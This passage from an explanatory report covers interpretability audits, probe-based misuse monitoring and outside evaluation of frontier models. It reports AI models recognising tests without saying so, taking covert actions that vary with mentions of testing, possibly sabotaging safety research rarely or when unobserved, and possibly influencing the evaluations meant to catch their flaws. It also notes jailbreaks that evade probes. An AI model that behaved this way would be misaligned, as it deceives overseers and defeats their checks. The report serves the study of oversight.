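The February card reports an NLA measurement of unspoken awareness on the blackmail test. The comparison across 16 evaluations appeared in May, three months after the model's release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include such checks in future pre-release audits.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

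Much less is publicly known about internal audits at other companies. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Anthropic published 150 pages on Opus 4.5. OpenAI's work with the testing organisation Apollo Research relied on models' written reasoning. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when researchers removed mentions of a test from that reasoning, and less common when they added them. The method is cheap and needs no dictionary, but it cannot detect what a model doesn't write down. Neither company appears to have published an audit that used a learned dictionary to examine a production model before release.

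### Fitting an audit between releases

Anthropic launched six models in the 117 days from May 28 to September 22, 2026, or one every 23 days on average, and the shortest gap was 12 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30. The other launches were on June 9, July 24, September 1 and September 22.

A company can prepare several models at once, so an audit can take longer than the gap between launches, but the same specialists may have to work on every model. Anthropic acknowledges that it was under time pressure with Opus 4.6, and that it used the model itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. It considers this a small risk for Opus 4.6, but warns that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to detect its flaws.

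Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the table estimates the work for a model the size of Llama-3.1 405B. It assumes one dictionary of 131,072 latents, trained on 1.28 billion tokens at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. It uses the same speeds and prices as earlier. The NLA estimate scales up the figure for Gemma 3 27B in proportion to parameter count.

| Step | Time | Computing cost | Can it start on an earlier checkpoint? |
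|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest activations | 22 hours on 80 GPUs | $5,200 | Yes |
| Train the dictionary | 5 hours on 8 GPUs | $120 | Yes |
| Label and score the latents | Depends on how many requests run at once | $5,400 | Yes |
| Train an NLA | 22 days on 16 GPUs, or 1.5 days on 240 | $26,000 | Yes |
| Check the dictionary on the final model | 15 minutes on 80 GPUs | $60 | No |
| Explain ten responses by tracing circuits | 120 working hours | Mostly staff time | Partly |

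The computing costs about $37,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of pretraining the model at the same prices. Staff time probably costs more. If the "hundreds of hours" for Opus 4.6 were 500 hours at $150 each, they would cost $75,000. Tracing ten circuits would take one researcher three working weeks, as long as the gap between the September launches.

Nearly all the slow steps can begin before the final model exists. Anthropic trained both the dictionary and the NLA on earlier snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that the NLA's descriptions were still relevant on later ones. In the last days before release, the team has to check the tools on the final model and repeat the most important experiments.

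The final stage of training could still add something that the older tools cannot represent. A developer could freeze the model for a few days before the release decision to leave time to examine the text on which the old dictionary's error has grown most.

### The running cost of monitoring

A monitor uses activations that the model has already computed, so its cost is only the additional arithmetic. A linear probe takes about $2d$ operations per token, and a dictionary's encoder takes about $2dM$. For one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, the encoder's share of the model's own computation is

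$$\frac{2dM}{2N} = \frac{4{,}096 \times 131{,}072}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 7\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other monitors. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Monitor | Added to Llama-3.1 8B | Added to Llama-3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 0.00005% | 0.000004% |
| 200 chosen latents in one layer | 0.01% | 0.0008% |
| All latents in one layer | 7% | 0.5% |
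| All latents in every layer | 215% | 67% |

Monitoring every layer of the smaller model would more than triple its computation. But a developer who monitors only 200 safety-related latents can skip computing the rest if each latent has its own firing threshold, as in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary. With a TopK dictionary, the monitor still has to score every latent. The choice of SAE can therefore change the computation needed for monitoring by a factor of several hundred.

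An NLA is far too expensive for routine safety checks, but a developer could use one to investigate the few conversations that a cheaper monitor flags.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because many resemble legitimate work on computer security.

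The main problem was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage has little effect on a long document. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −1 and 20 harmful tokens score 5 each. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 - 80 \times 1}{100} = 0.2,$$

which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.99, and the probe misses it.

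Training on long prompts would have increased training costs more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines the scores. Their MultiMax probe uses

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \left( v_h \cdot y_j \right),$$

where $y_j$ is a transformed version of the activation at token $j$, and each of the $H$ directions $v_h$ can respond to a different sign of harm. Only the highest score for each direction counts, so harmless text cannot dilute it. However, a longer prompt also gives more tokens a chance to score highly by accident. Another version averages the scores within short windows, by default ten tokens long, and uses the highest window. A single odd token then has less influence.

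False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. If 100 of 10 million daily requests are attacks, a probe that catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests would catch 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If Google blocked every flagged request, over 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to the language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. One such system cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt. The best probes alone performed about as well as the language model at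 less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Two Anthropic studies from 2025 and 2026, which Kramár and colleagues cite, also found that probes are promising for detecting misuse and need little compute. To handle long conversations, the 2025 study kept a running average that weighted each new token's score and the previous average equally, then used the highest value the average reached. When Anthropic's own staff used Opus 4.6 before its release, however, the company had another language model review about 10% of Opus's actions.

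Probes satisfy most of the four requirements. A developer can prepare one before release, run it on every request, and measure its misses on a collection of known attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on several kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, including long prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But a miss rate on known attacks does not measure how well the probe works against someone who keeps changing the request until it gets through. Their new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The study covered only users' prompts, so it did not measure how well probes detect harm in a model's responses.

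### Measuring what an audit misses

An audit's miss rate is much harder to measure, because each test needs a whole model with a known flaw. In the auditing game described earlier, agents with an NLA but no training data missed the root cause in 88% of runs. That figure comes from one artificial flaw in one model.

A perfect score on a small number of models leaves plenty of room for misses too. If a check finds all of $n$ planted flaws, and the models are independent, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

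$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten of its test models, which gives a 95% upper bound on its miss rate of $m \approx 26\%$. Researchers would need 299 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. They could make that many test models by fine-tuning small ones, but the result might not apply to large models or to flaws that develop naturally.

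The repeatability of audits is also largely untested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and several NLAs for open models, so outsiders can try the method, but only Anthropic can repeat the audit of Opus 4.6.

### What outside evaluators can check

The outside tests of Opus 4.6 were short. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might sabotage such work very rarely or only when confident of not being caught. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment.

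Both organisations based their published conclusions on how the model behaved. An outside interpretability audit would need deeper access:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Test behaviour | Cannot examine unspoken test recognition directly |
| Activations on chosen text | Train probes and dictionaries, check labels | 42 TB for one layer in the 405B example |
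| Permission to change activations | Test whether a latent causes a behaviour | The developer must provide special software |
| Full weights | Run any of these tools, including NLAs | Theft or leaks |

The developer could let evaluators run their software on its computers and take away only the results, which would reduce the risk of the weights being stolen. Three days might be enough to check a sample of the developer's labels this way, but not to build a separate set of tools.

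Outside evaluators could also measure how often the developer's team misses flaws. An evaluator would train a secret flaw into a copy of the model and ask the team to find it with their usual methods. This would test the people and procedures as well as the tools, and the evaluator would not have to build a feature dictionary.

No law appears to require a developer to inspect a model's activations before release. According to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic's safety framework requires a written argument about misalignment risks once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In it, the company must identify the main risks and explain how it has reduced them. Interpretability could supply some of the evidence, but the card does not describe it as a requirement.

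### Does a clean result show that a model is safe?

One view is that an incomplete catalogue is still useful because a discovery can be valid without complete coverage. For example, the memorised wrong answer in Opus 4.6 would still be real if the dictionary had omitted half the model's concepts. Investigators can also compare several tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and dictionary latents, and recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them.

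Critics worry that developers will treat an audit that finds nothing as reassuring, even if the tools covered only a small part of the model. Several clean results may provide little more evidence of safety than one if all the tools read the same layer.

Both views can be right, because discoveries and clean results provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose that investigators initially think there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that their audit never raises a false alarm. If it misses 88% of such flaws, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

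$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.88}{0.10 \times 0.88 + 0.90} \approx 8.9\%.$$

If the audit misses only 10%, the chance falls to about 1.1%. A developer therefore has to measure the miss rate before using a clean audit as evidence of safety.
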